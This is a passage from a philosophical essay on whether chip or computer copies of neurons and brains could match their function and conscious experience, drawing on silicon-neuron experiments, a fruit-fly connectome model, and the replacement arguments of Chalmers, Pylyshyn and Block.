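A model can match the voltage so much better than the spikes because spikes are brief. The voltage score is 100% minus the typical error (the root mean square) as a percentage of the full voltage range. Suppose that a neuron fires four spikes a second, each a one-millisecond jump across the full range, and that a model misses them all but is otherwise perfect. The model is wrong by the full range for 0.4% of the time, so its typical error is √0.004, or about 6%, and it scores 94% without predicting a single spike. The model of Abu-Hassan and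 colleagues did much better than that, but a high voltage score is still weak evidence that a copy would send the right signals to other neurons.

The researchers compared the living cells with a software simulation of the circuit's equations. In a separate test, the equations for a simpler circuit closely reproduced the voltage of an actual chip. The models include slow currents that make the hippocampal neuron's firing adapt to a constant input, so they reflect some effects of the recent past. But they treat the neuron as a single compartment, without synapses or the spikes that dendrites can produce. The fitting procedure also averages out the cell's random fluctuations, which improves the estimates but leaves the copy without the cell's noise. For the breathing neuron, the largest errors came when the current pushed the voltage down more strongly than it had during fitting. A neuron meets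 many more conditions in a lifetime than in one second, so such errors would probably become more common in a longer comparison.

An artificial neuron connected to a living circuit is tested differently, because its output affects the input it receives next. The Transmitter's *Artificial neurons may repair damaged cells and circuits* reports that the same team was using its device to modulate breathing and pacemaker rhythms in live rats and sheep, and was developing silicon synapses to connect several chips. If such a device kept an animal breathing normally for months, it would show that silicon can do one of a living circuit's jobs for a long time. The device might still not match the original neurons spike by spike, because the body corrects many errors in breathing. For example, a late breath lets carbon dioxide build up, which makes the next breath more urgent.

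The right connections aren't enough either. In a 1989 lecture, the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás argued that one type of neuron can't take over the function of another, even if both have the same connections and release the same transmitters. He compared a cell from the thalamus with one from the inferior olive, a structure in the brain stem. The two have very different intrinsic electrical properties. Cells in the inferior olive can produce a rhythm without any rhythmic input, so their response to a signal depends partly on when it arrives in the cycle. His principle, known as Llinás's law, rules out a copy that reproduces the brain's wiring but uses a standard neuron everywhere. It doesn't rule out silicon, because both cells in the example are living neurons made of the same kinds of material. Abu-Hassan and colleagues' approach is consistent with the law, since they chose a different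 set of ion channels for each type of cell.

### How small errors add up

An error much smaller than the noise can still become detectable over a long history. Suppose a copied neuron has the same noise as the original, plus a constant bias equal to 1% of the noise's standard deviation. Someone guessing from a single response which neuron produced it would be right only 50.2% of the time. Over n independent operations, the total bias grows in proportion to n, but the standard deviation of the total noise grows only in proportion to √n. Their ratio is 0.01√n, which reaches 1 after 10,000 operations, or about 17 minutes at ten operations a second. An observer who saw all the responses would then be right about 69% of the time, and after 40,000 operations about 84% of the time.

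This supports Godfrey-Smith's complaint about comparing single operations. The copy's bias is well within the range of the noise in each operation, but it affects the distribution of whole histories.

The same calculation supports Chalmers, because the bias in his example is far smaller than 1%. His illustrative figures are noise at the 10⁻¹⁰ level and a copy precise to 10⁻²⁰, so the bias is at most about 10⁻¹⁰ of the noise and takes about 10²⁰ operations to become noticeable. One neuron performing a thousand operations a second would need about three billion years. If a brain's 10¹⁴ synapses each handled one spike a second and all had the same bias, the brain would reach 10²⁰ operations in about 12 days. But only an observer who could combine the records of all the synapses would notice the bias. An engineer could also store ten more decimal places, which would raise the number of operations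 needed to 10⁴⁰ and the time for the same brain to about 3 × 10¹⁸ years.

Rounding is therefore unlikely to make a careful copy go wrong. A missing process is more serious, because the error it causes can grow with use. Suppose that random variation in a neuron's response delay has a standard deviation of 100 microseconds, and that a copy's delay is always 4 microseconds too short. If we divide the error at each spike by the standard deviation and square the result, the error becomes noticeable when the squares add up to 1. Each spike adds 0.0016, so this takes 625 spikes. Suppose instead that the original's delay grows by 4 microseconds with every spike, as in the experiment on isolated neurons, while the copy's delay stays constant. The error is then 4 microseconds at the first spike, 8 at the second and 12 at the third, and the sum of squares reaches 1 after only 12 spikes. More decimal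 places wouldn't help, because the copy lacks the process that lengthens the delay.

These calculations assume that the noise in each operation is independent of the noise in the others. If the noise tends to persist from one operation to the next, averaging removes it more slowly, so a constant bias is harder to detect. With a correlation of 0.9 between the noise in successive operations, the 1% bias becomes noticeable after about 190,000 operations instead of 10,000. If the noise tends to reverse from one operation to the next, the bias becomes noticeable sooner.

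Operations can also depend on one another because the system carries its state forward. Suppose that, at each step, a system multiplies a quantity's departure from its normal value by a, then adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 and, in the copy, a bias of 0.01. The outcome depends on a:

- If a is 0.9, earlier departures fade. The bias eventually shifts the quantity by 0.1, but the noise spreads it out with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the shift is only about 4% of the spread, however long the system runs.
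- If a is 1, earlier departures stay as they are. After 10,000 steps, the shift and the spread are both 100, and the shift is growing faster.
- If a is 2, earlier departures double at every step, as they can in a chaotic system. Both the shift and the spread soon become enormous, but the shift stays just under 2% of the spread.

A chaotic system is the hardest to follow on a particular occasion, but it amplifies the noise as much as the bias, so the bias changes the distribution of outcomes very little. If the sign of the quantity decided between two actions, the bias would change the probability of one of them from 50% to about 50.7%. The bias grows most relative to the noise in a system that preserves every change, as a very reliable memory would. Mechanisms that correct the brain's own errors, for example by strengthening synapses when activity falls, also limit the effect of many errors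 in a copy. An observer with a complete record of the steps could still detect the bias after about 10,000 of them, even if the bias hardly affected the system's present state.

### Comparing the original with itself

Godfrey-Smith compares a history in which the neurons stay with one in which chips replace them. But two histories in which the neurons stay would also differ. If someone could start the same brain twice from exactly the same state and with the same input, different synapses would release transmitter in each run by chance. If the cortex amplifies such events as strongly as London and colleagues estimated, the two runs' spike patterns would differ within a fraction of a second. Plasticity would then preserve some of the differences. A difference between a copy's history and the original's is therefore not evidence of a functional difference. To compare them fairly, we have to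 check whether their distributions of histories differ by more than the original differs from itself.

We can't tell whether a copy behaves like the original just by measuring the average distance between their histories. For the synapse whose release probability depends on its past, the numbers of releases in two runs of ten spikes differ by 3.64 on average. A run of this synapse and a run of the copy whose probability is always 1/2 differ by only 2.95 on average, so the copy seems closer to the original than another run of the original does. The copy usually gives about five releases, while the original often gives far more or far fewer.

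Statisticians deal with this by also comparing the copy with itself. They double the average distance between the original and the copy, then subtract the average distance between two runs of the original and the average distance between two runs of the copy. Two runs of this copy differ by 1.76 releases on average, so the result is 2 × 2.95 − 3.64 − 1.76, or about 0.5. It would be zero if the copy had the same distribution as the original. For a single spike, the result is zero because both synapses release transmitter half of the time. Comparing ten spikes reveals a difference that comparing one spike misses, and natural divergence between runs can't explain it.

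Nobody can restart a living brain from the same state, so we would have to estimate how far two runs of it would diverge. Dvorkin and Ziv's pairs of synapses provide a partial substitute. The two synapses in a pair received the same spikes, yet their changes in size were only weakly correlated. If a copied synapse followed the original no more closely than this, it wouldn't be a bad copy for that reason alone.

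The silicon neuron's spike score of 29% should also be compared with a baseline, the score that two recordings of the same cell would get with the same current. If that baseline were 35%, the model would be almost as good as another run of the cell, but if it were 90%, the model would have missed a great deal. Abu-Hassan and colleagues write that a living neuron's response to steps of current isn't reproducible, because small fluctuations in voltage shift its spikes, so they preferred to test their models with more complicated currents. The neurons in Mainen and Sejnowski's slices responded very consistently to a fluctuating current, so the baseline may well have been high.

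Divergence between runs also affects Chalmers' thought experiments, such as the one in which a switch moves control back and forth between some of a person's neurons and a silicon duplicate. If the two run side by side with independent noise, they will soon be in different states even if the duplicate is perfect, and the person's behaviour might change abruptly at the switch. To avoid this, the duplicate would have to copy the neurons' current state each time it took control. This doesn't refute Chalmers, because he requires corresponding states when he compares two systems, but it means the imagined device must be more complicated than a chip that only receives the same inputs.

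His claim that the copy has the same behavioural capacities needs a similar qualification, because capacities also depend on what happens to a system over time. A chance event might lead someone to take up the violin and be able to play it ten years later. A copy made before that event might never learn, so its capacities would differ from the original's even though the copy was accurate when it started. But the original might also never have learned if it had run again from the same state. The claim is therefore about what both systems could do and become from the moment of copying, and it can be true even if they later have different abilities.

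Comparing distributions of histories answers Godfrey-Smith's objection if the objection is that noise and plasticity make a copy's history depart from the original's, because they would also make a second run of the original depart from the first. It doesn't answer him if the copy varies or changes in a different way. He expects replacement to alter "fidelity of repetition", or how closely a system repeats an action, among other things. If a copy's movements varied less than the original's, that difference would count against it. He is also right that no real copy is likely to have exactly the same distribution, so similarity will still come in degrees.

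To match closely over many years, an engineer would have to include every slow process that matters, with the right noise. The existing experiments can't show whether anyone has succeeded, because they compared artificial neurons with a real or simulated cell for only a few seconds at a time, too short to reveal the slow changes that Gal and Marom observed.

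## Applying the standard to machines

Machines proposed as duplicates range from computer programs to living cells in a dish, and four questions help to compare them. Does the machine's behaviour vary from one occasion to the next, as a brain's does? Does its past change its later responses, as a neuron's does? Do signals connected with energy and upkeep, such as adenosine, affect what it does? Does it maintain itself?

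The most familiar candidate is an ordinary computer running a model of a brain. Engineers also build neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses directly. Some of these chips are analogue, meaning that their voltages vary continuously. A Brownian computer uses the random movement of molecules to drive its calculations. Biologists can also grow neural tissue in the laboratory. Rough answers for each are:

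| Machine | Noise | History dependence | Metabolic signals | Self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer running a fly model based on wiring | Only in the stimulus | Very short | None | None |
| Computer running a fuller brain model | As accurate as the measurements behind it | As accurate as the measurements behind it | Possible, as stored quantities | Simulated only |
| Neuromorphic or analogue chip | The chip's own, unless engineers match the brain's | Whatever engineers build in | Possible, if engineers add them | None |
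| Brownian computer | Physical, but mainly affects timing | Whatever engineers build in | Possible, if engineers add them | None |
| Cultured neural tissue | That of living neurons | That of living neurons | Present, except those from the body | Within each cell |

A machine could do well on all four questions without duplicating any brain, because none of them is about which neurons connect to which.

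### A fly brain built from its wiring diagram

The fruit fly *Drosophila* is a good test case because researchers have mapped the connections in its brain. The map, called a connectome, comes from electron-microscope images and includes about 50 million synaptic connections. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned it into a working model of 127,400 neurons.

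Every neuron in the model follows the same rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts and drifts back there after any disturbance. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes, returns to −52 and can't spike again for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike then raises or lowers the voltage of each cell the neuron connects to, depending on whether its transmitter excites or inhibits that cell, by an amount proportional to the number of synapses between them. With the published values, one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, so a single spike would need to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire.

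The researchers took all these values from earlier work except the strength of a synapse. They chose that strength so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would make one motor neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. This motor neuron helps extend the proboscis, the mouthpart a fly pushes out to feed.

To test the model, the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and checked whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them produced it. It had predicted no movement for the other 95, but four of them produced some. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 92 types, or 87%, so the ten correct positive predictions are more impressive than the overall score. Of all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% agreed with experiments,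 or 84% if this test is excluded.

Some of the successful predictions were surprising. Earlier research had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracted flies to weak salt solutions. In the model, activating these neurons suppressed feeding, except when the sugar signal was strong, and living flies did the same. In a circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell. These results depended on the actual wiring. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated the feeding motor neuron in only one of 100 simulations, compared with all 100 with the correct wiring.

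The model nevertheless does badly on all four questions. Its only randomness is in the timing of the input spikes. The synapses never change strength, and a neuron's voltage loses almost every trace of an input within a tenth of a second, although loops of neurons could keep activity going for longer. No part of the model maintains itself, and it has no internal state to represent hunger. Hunger changes how real flies respond, mainly by acting on their sugar-sensing neurons, but a researcher would have to imitate it by changing the model's input.

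The fly model's mistakes show that some of the details it omits matter even for simple behaviour. Activating a neuron type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, perhaps by inhibiting another cell that suppresses the movement. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Phantom has nothing to inhibit. The model also failed to predict the role of a type called Usnea, which may rely on neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the model leaves out. When the researchers blocked a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, flies behaved much as they did when Usnea was silenced.

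The model is also insensitive to some large changes. The team made every synapse 30% weaker or 30% stronger, adjusted the sensory input to compensate, and still got 85% and 88% of the predictions right. This is reassuring for anyone looking for the neurons involved in feeding, but it also means that the tests could barely distinguish the model from versions with substantially different synapses. Shiu and colleagues write that the model's exact firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. They have shown that it matches a fly at a coarse level of detail, mostly in which neurons can activate which others during a one-second simulation. That was enough for Sapkal and colleagues to use the model to identify neurons that regulate walking.

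### Fuller simulations and brain-like chips

Giving the fly model a better memory wouldn't take much storage. Storing six fading traces of past activity for each of the 50 million connections, enough to cover a day, would take 300 million numbers, or about 1.2 gigabytes. It would be harder to find out what those numbers should be and how they should change. Electron-microscope images of a preserved brain show where its synapses are, but not how reliably each one released transmitter or how recent activity had changed it. Shiu and colleagues also couldn't identify gap junctions from the images.

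Speed is another limitation. Simulating one second of the fly's response to sugar took about five minutes on a single processor thread, so the model ran about 300 times slower than a fly. It couldn't control a body at that speed, though its predictions aren't affected. Faster computers would help, but a model that included the chemistry inside each cell would need far more calculation.

Neuromorphic chips could reduce the time and energy required. Digital ones calculate each neuron's state with ordinary logic circuits, so on the four questions they differ little from a conventional computer running the same model. An analogue chip can have a real voltage that rises and falls like a neuron's, as in the silicon neurons that Abu-Hassan and colleagues designed.

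An analogue chip also has physical noise, but not necessarily the right kind. Heat makes its currents fluctuate, and two transistors made to the same design usually differ slightly. This difference is a lasting bias rather than noise, so its effects could build up over many operations. Engineers would have to correct it and then match the fluctuations to those of ion channels and synapses. They would also have to add plasticity and metabolic signals, as a programmer would. Seth thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or more like a living thing. Analogue hardware is a step towards being more like a brain, but it does not make a machine maintain itself as a living thing does.

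### Molecular machines

Some machines already work at the scale of a cell's chemistry. In *Minds, machines, and molecules*, Brunet and Halina (2020) use them to challenge the conclusion Godfrey-Smith drew from his account of metabolism. They take three criteria from that account: scale, context and stochasticity. Living activity takes place in the molecular storm inside cells, and its individual steps are random. Brunet and Halina argue that molecular machines such as Brownian computers resemble metabolism in all three respects and could serve as a basis for AI. They conclude that such machines are candidates for sentience if the criteria are right.

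In a Brownian computer, random collisions move the parts back and forth between the steps of a calculation, and a small energy supply makes forward moves more likely. If 60% of the moves go forward and 40% go back, a calculation with 100 steps takes about 500 moves, give or take about 110, but still reaches the same answer. Cells also use random motion by biasing it in a useful direction.

Godfrey-Smith can reply that a machine could meet these criteria in its hardware without meeting them in its cognition. Harrison, Rorot and Laukaityte (2022) make this kind of objection in *Mind the matter*. They quote Brunet and Halina's proposal for "universal Brownian circuitry" that would extract useful computation from tiny fluctuations, with cognitive processes running on top. A universal computer can run any program, and each program should produce the same results on it as on a silicon chip. The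 random collisions would then affect how long a thought took but not its content. In a brain, by contrast, random molecular events can change which neurons fire.

This reply works against a universal computer but not against every molecular machine. Engineers could build a molecular machine for a single purpose and let molecular fluctuations affect its results. Harrison and colleagues also argue that programming cognition on a molecular computer would be as difficult as programming it on silicon. That may be true, but the difficulty of building a machine doesn't show that a successful one would lack anything.

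Harrison and colleagues would prefer to start with active matter, in which each unit converts energy into its own movement, as self-propelled oil droplets do. By contrast, a thin layer of liquid heated evenly from below can form a regular pattern of hexagons, but its molecules are passive and the pattern depends on the outside heat. They also draw on a proposal by Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio for robots with soft, vulnerable bodies that must stay within a narrow range of conditions to survive. Such a robot would come closer to self-maintenance than a laptop does, but like the oil droplet, it would not rebuild its own parts.

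### Electrical rhythms across the brain

In his 2023 talk, Godfrey-Smith proposes a requirement that Brunet and Halina's three criteria don't include. He conjectures that experience depends on two features of nervous systems working together: the network of synapses and large-scale electrical patterns, such as the brain waves recorded from the scalp. These patterns come more from ion movements too weak to trigger a spike than from spikes. He thinks they could help explain why experience at any moment combines the object of attention with background sensations, bodily feelings and mood. If many influences disturb a single brain-wide pattern, its state at each moment will reflect all of them.

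Part of his evidence comes from flies. In a 2003 study, Bruno van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan moved a shape through a fly's field of view and recorded two electrical responses, a rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles a second and a slower wave. The fast rhythm changed with reward and with the object's shape, while the slow wave changed with how the object was lit against its background. In a sleep-like state, the fast rhythm was much weaker but the slow wave was not. The fast rhythm therefore seemed connected with attention.

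Martyna Grabowska and colleagues tested this connection further in 2020. They showed flies a large and a small object, each flickering at a different rate. They could tell which object a fly was attending to by which flicker appeared most strongly in its brain activity. Flies normally prefer larger objects. The researchers then paired the smaller object with a reward by using light to activate a reward circuit in the brain. The flies became more likely to attend to the smaller object, and their fast rhythm synchronized with its flicker.

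These experiments connect the rhythm with attention in a brain of about 200,000 neurons that has no cortex. But the researchers changed what the flies found rewarding, not the rhythm itself, so the rhythm could accompany attention without contributing to it. A stronger test would disrupt the rhythm directly and check whether attention failed. Ned Block suggested to Godfrey-Smith that if large-scale rhythms matter so much to consciousness, one might expect flickering electric lights to have obvious effects on experience. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and doesn't claim to have an answer.

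Shiu and colleagues' model of the same animal has no such rhythm when nothing is stimulating it, because all its neurons are silent. A researcher could add up the model's voltages to get an overall electrical signal, but the signal would have no effect, since the neurons respond only to spikes. A programmer could add an equation that made spikes more or less likely as the signal rose and fell, but Godfrey-Smith would not accept this, because he requires a machine to have the relevant properties and not merely model them. An analogue chip could do better, since real electrical oscillations could spread across it and affect its circuits. A Brownian computer in a liquid would meet the requirement only if someone designed it to have such activity.

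The new requirement is also less strict than his earlier emphasis on metabolism might suggest. In the talk, he says that a conscious machine might not have to be alive or contain the same materials as an animal. It would need suitable large-scale activity, a network of interactions and a point of view based on sensing and acting. A functionalist could accept much of this. If brain waves affect when neurons fire, they are part of the brain's causal structure, so a detailed enough description should already include them.

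### Biological computationalism

Milinkovic and Aru have tried to define more generally how the physical processes in a brain differ from those in a computer. In *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* and a 2026 journal article, they present a view they call biological computationalism. They accept that brains compute but argue that brains do so differently from ordinary computers. Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* includes their summary of the three features that make the difference.

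The first is that the brain mixes discrete events with continuous change. Spikes are separate events, but they depend on voltages and chemical concentrations that vary smoothly, and each spike changes those quantities. Some neurons never spike and instead signal with a voltage that can take any value within a range. Milinkovic cites research from the 1990s in which such signals carried more information per second than spikes. A digital model can only approximate the continuous part. But SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025), a blog post about the theory, replies that the approximation's errors only have to be smaller than the brain's own variation from one occasion to the next. This is essentially Chalmers' argument from noise, and it needs the same precautions about bias and missing processes.

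The second feature is that the brain's levels cannot be separated. Every processor has an instruction set, a fixed list of operations that programs can use. A programmer can work out what a program will do from these operations without knowing about the transistors. Milinkovic calls the program level closed for this reason, and argues that the brain has no such level. Ion channels, dendrites, circuits and large-scale activity all affect one another, so changing the physical parts also changes the computation.

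SelfAwarePatterns objects that software is a configuration of hardware, so a running program isn't separate from its material either. The post adds that software can imitate other hardware. The first point is true but doesn't answer the claim about closed levels. Engineers design computers so that a program's steps follow their own rules despite small differences between transistors. Neurons also follow their own rules only if a coarse description of them is lumpable. If Milinkovic and Aru are right that they don't, a copy has to include finer details. That counts against a simple model such as Shiu and colleagues', but a computer could still simulate the finer level if that level has regular rules.

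The third feature is that limits on energy shape what the brain computes. Milinkovic points to neurons that adjust their potassium channels instead of adding sodium channels, so each spike uses less energy. The NESS's *Biological vs Artificial Consciousness* (2025), another blog post, accepts that energy has shaped the brain but suggests that this may be incidental to consciousness. A machine could have different physical limits or effectively none. The post also describes the dispute as mainly one of degree, since even early supporters of the computational view recognized that biology constrains how brains process information.

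Energy limits come in degrees, and computers have them too. An overheated laptop slows down but normally still gives the same answers. Food shortage made the neurons of Padamsey's mice less selective, so it changed the result and not only the speed. A program could reproduce this effect, but Milinkovic and Aru would regard that as simulating the constraint rather than being subject to it, which leads back to the disagreement over simulated metabolism.

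They conclude that if consciousness depends on this kind of computation, a conscious machine must physically work in this way, whatever it is made of. They don't claim that only carbon-based life could be conscious. Milinkovic said in The Brighter Side of News article *Scientists rethink consciousness in the age of intelligent machines* that this would require new forms of hardware. The NESS disagrees. It expects that a sufficiently powerful computer simulating every aspect of a brain's function would be conscious, but admits that it is unclear how anyone could find out.

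### Neural tissue in a dish

Cultured neurons do well on the four questions because they are alive. They depend on laboratory staff for food and warmth and get hormones only if someone adds them, but neurons in a living animal also rely on outside support.

A dish of neurons isn't a duplicate of a brain, because its cells form their own connections and it lacks the sense organs and muscles that give a brain's activity most of its effects. Shiu and colleagues' model, by contrast, includes most of the connections in one fly's brain but little of what happens inside each cell. Researchers can also grow cerebral organoids, small pieces of tissue that develop some of the structure of a brain. Godfrey-Smith treats these as a different case from AI. He thinks that organoids, and machines that combine artificial parts with enough neural tissue, may raise practical problems quite soon.

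If biologists someday grew tissue with the same organization as a particular brain, the tissue could meet the standard much more easily than a computer could. But it would be made of the same kinds of cells and molecules as the original, so it would provide no evidence that another material could have that organization.

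## What the differences imply for mental states

Most artificial copies of a brain would differ from it at least slightly, for example in the timing of their signals or in how their responses changed over the years. It doesn't follow that their minds would differ too. Many philosophers think that replacing neurons with chips would leave a person's mind exactly as it was, but their arguments are about chips that do everything the neurons did. The same arguments may prove less about chips that only approximate what the neurons did.

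### Pylyshyn's chips

In 1980 Searle argued that running a program isn't enough for understanding. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts, he imagined himself alone in a room, following a program for responding to Chinese characters that people slip under the door. The people outside think someone in the room speaks Chinese, but Searle understands no Chinese. He concluded that a computer wouldn't understand Chinese by running the program either, and that understanding depends on causal powers that brains have.

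Zenon Pylyshyn (1980), in *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, answered Searle with a thought experiment in which chips gradually replace a person's brain cells, each turning inputs into outputs exactly as the old cell did. The person would presumably go on talking as before. But if Searle were right, the person would eventually stop meaning anything by the words, which would become mere noises made by the circuits. Pylyshyn thought this made Searle's view hard to believe. He considered whether the person's words would still mean anything, not what the person would feel.

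### Fading qualia

Chalmers used a similar story to argue about qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. In his 1995 version, each chip has sensors that pick up electrical signals and ions, and devices that convert its output back into electrical and chemical signals. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, a digital connection between the chips replaces the chemistry between the neurons. The process ends with a brain made entirely of silicon, which Chalmers calls Robot. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that Robot has no experiences.

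In that case, the person's experience must have disappeared at some point during the replacement. If it disappeared all at once, replacing a single neuron could have eliminated a whole field of experience, and reconnecting the neuron could have restored it. If surgeons replaced that neuron in smaller stages, changing a few molecules could have the same effect. Chalmers knows of no fundamental law of nature that produces such a sudden change. Even in a chaotic system, the effect of a small difference varies continuously with its size, so there are intermediate cases.

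The alternative is that experience faded. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through the replacement and watching a basketball game. Joe says the uniforms are bright red and yellow, and complains about the noise and his throbbing headache. But he sees only a pale pink, hears a distant rumble and feels a slight twinge. Because his organization hasn't changed, he also judges that the colours are bright. He reasons normally, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that Joe's experience never faded.

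People do sometimes lose experiences gradually or make large mistakes about them. Someone falling asleep has fainter experiences but also responds less, whereas Joe's responses stay the same. Some patients who have gone blind insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that something has damaged these patients' ability to form beliefs, while Joe's works normally. Searle suggested a different outcome, in which the person realizes that they are going blind but hears their own voice calmly reporting a red object. The person would need new beliefs for that to happen, but Chalmers argues that nothing in the brain could correspond to them, because its processing is the same as it would have been without the chips.

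### Dancing qualia

The fading argument allows that the silicon brain might have experiences of a different kind, such as seeing blue where the original sees red. Someone halfway through the replacement might see an intermediate colour but would still be right that it was vivid and different from yellow. Chalmers therefore uses a second thought experiment.

Suppose that engineers compare versions of the brain with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the neurons replaced by chips, and that the experience changes from red to blue over these ten steps. Ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to such a large difference, so at least one step must make a difference that a person would notice if they had both experiences. The engineers take the version just before that step and add the next version's extra chips as a backup circuit. A switch determines whether these chips or the neurons they would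 replace affect the rest of the brain.

Each flip of the switch changes how an apple on the table looks to the person, from red to blue or back. But the organization is the same in both positions, and so is everything the person is disposed to think or say. They can stare at the apple while someone flips the switch repeatedly and never notice a change. Chalmers thinks this is even harder to accept than fading, because the change is sudden.

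Chalmers admits that his argument has gaps. Someone could, without absurdity, fail to notice a change from dark red to a very slightly darker red. A circuit that ran much faster or slower than the neurons couldn't take their place, so the argument doesn't directly show that speed is irrelevant to experience. He thinks it would be arbitrary if speed changed experience when nothing else could, but a real copy is likely to differ from a brain in speed, among other respects.

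Some people may have inverted colour experience. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll in January 2026, Block described a condition that the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin has discussed. People tell red from green mainly by using two kinds of light-sensitive cell, called cones, each with its own pigment. One genetic change puts the first pigment in both kinds of cone, and another puts the second pigment in both. Either change alone causes colour blindness, but someone with both changes would have the pigments swapped and could still tell red from green. Red things might look to them the way green things look to other people.

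This possibility is compatible with organizational invariance if the brain treats the two kinds of cone differently, because these people's organization then differs from other people's. If the brain treats the cones exactly alike, exchanging the pigments leaves the organization unchanged, and the principle implies that these people see colours normally. Block says that nobody can test the assumptions behind the case.

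### When the chips are only nearly right

Chalmers holds the brain's organization constant in both of his arguments. But Godfrey-Smith expects small functional differences to accumulate during the replacement. He argues that if they do, there is no reason to believe that experience stays the same. It could change "First a little, then a lot."

Joe's case would then be more like falling asleep, since his functioning would change along with his experience. The two positions of the switch would no longer be equivalent either. Someone who measured the person's reactions precisely enough could tell which circuit was in use, even if the person couldn't.

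This objection shows that the replacement arguments fail to rule out a change in experience. It doesn't show that experience would change, and it doesn't count against organizational invariance itself.

A defender of Chalmers could revise the fading argument to allow for small differences. Suppose that Joe's signals arrive a millisecond late, but he still calls the uniforms bright red and can distinguish all the shades he did before. If he really sees only pale pink, he is almost as badly mistaken as in the original story, because the delay doesn't mean he suspects that the colours have faded. It is therefore still hard to believe that such a large loss of experience could accompany such a tiny functional difference. Godfrey-Smith can answer that the functional differences would grow too, but if they grew enough to change Joe's judgements, the fading would start to show in what he said.

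The revised argument is weaker against slow changes. Block told Carroll that the lens of the eye yellows with age, so his colour vision is yellower than a younger person's. Block has had one lens replaced and can tell the difference between his eyes. Someone with two ageing lenses can't make that comparison and may never notice the change, although nothing is wrong with their reasoning.

A yellowing lens resembles the kind of change Godfrey-Smith has in mind, in which a small functional difference grows and experience gradually changes with it. The lens changes the light that reaches the retina, so the example doesn't show that experience can change while everything functional stays the same. Closing one eye and then the other, like Chalmers' switch, can reveal a difference that built up too slowly to notice.

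### Block's objection to perfect copies

Block thinks the replacement arguments fail even if the chips are perfect. In an exchange with the philosopher Michael Tye, which Godfrey-Smith quotes, Block first questions whether a chip could simulate processes such as the slow spread of transmitters and the traffic through gap junctions quickly enough in a small space. He then grants Chalmers the perfect chips, but argues that inferring from unchanged behaviour that experience can't have changed begs the question, because that is what the two sides disagree about.

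Block can make sense of Joe's mistake by distinguishing two kinds of consciousness. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, decisions and reports. Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to have an experience. In these terms, Joe's phenomenal consciousness has faded, but he still has normal access to information about the uniforms and bases his judgements on it.

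Chalmers's argument that the same organization brings the same experience isn't circular, however, because it relies on the further premise that a rational person whose mind is working normally can't be badly wrong about their own experience. Everyday life supports this premise, but the evidence comes entirely from people with living brains. Someone who suspects that experience depends on biology has little reason to expect the premise to hold for a half-silicon brain, so the argument may not persuade them.

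Chalmers objects to the suspicion by noting that the molecules in a living brain change constantly while its neurons keep working as before. If experience depended on such molecular details, our own experiences might be changing dramatically all the time without our noticing. He concludes that functional organization is the only principled way to separate changes that affect experience from changes that don't.

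Block told Carroll that he cares about the mechanism rather than the material, and that neurons might work with different ions from the ones they use now. Replacing one potassium ion with another leaves the mechanism in place, so he doesn't have to accept that our experiences are constantly changing. A digital chip, however, may calculate the right outputs without using the same mechanism.

### Block's proposal about electrical and chemical signals

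Block develops this view in a 2025 paper, *Can only meat machines be conscious?*, by distinguishing roles from realizers. A role is a pattern of causes and effects, such as adding two numbers, and a realizer is whatever carries it out, such as electrical switches or mechanical gears. Computational functionalists think the right computations are enough for consciousness. Block suggests that consciousness may also require a particular kind of realizer. His view differs from that of Cao, who doubts that silicon could have a brain's organization at all.

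Block's main candidate is the way brains convert signals from one form to another. A signal is electrical inside a neuron, becomes chemical at most synapses and is electrical again in the next cell. He told Carroll that this idea was "just a speculation" but offered some evidence from evolution. Comb jellies, a group of soft-bodied sea animals, had a purely electrical nervous system at least at one stage. Block thinks they were an evolutionary dead end, while animals with both kinds of signalling became much more complex. He acknowledged that scientists are still debating the early history of animals.

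Even if Block is right about that history, it suggests only that chemical synapses help build complex brains. Godfrey-Smith thinks that a mixture of electrical and chemical signals may be almost inevitable in all but the simplest nervous systems. A brain that relied on spreading chemicals would be slow, and a purely electrical one would have trouble rewiring itself through experience. He doesn't see how conversion between the two kinds of signal helps explain why there is any experience, and he thinks his own proposal about brain-wide rhythms does this better.

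*Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, reports that Block considers two possible functions of chemical signals, inhibition and learning. He admits that electrical synapses can also inhibit neurons. Learning does require chemical synapses in living brains, but a chip can store changes in connection strength in other ways.

The post sums up the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's reaction to the paper as "Where's the mechanism?" It also argues that any realizer has a causal role at a lower level. If signal conversion matters because of how it affects later signals, a detailed enough description of the brain's organization already includes those effects, and another material could perhaps produce them. If it matters for some other reason, Block hasn't yet identified that reason.

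Block accepts that explaining why biology is necessary would take a breakthrough. He says we can judge whether another kind of being is conscious only by comparing it with ourselves, and that we don't know whether to compare the computations or the mechanisms that carry them out. He gives each option a probability of 50%.

### Variation in a living brain

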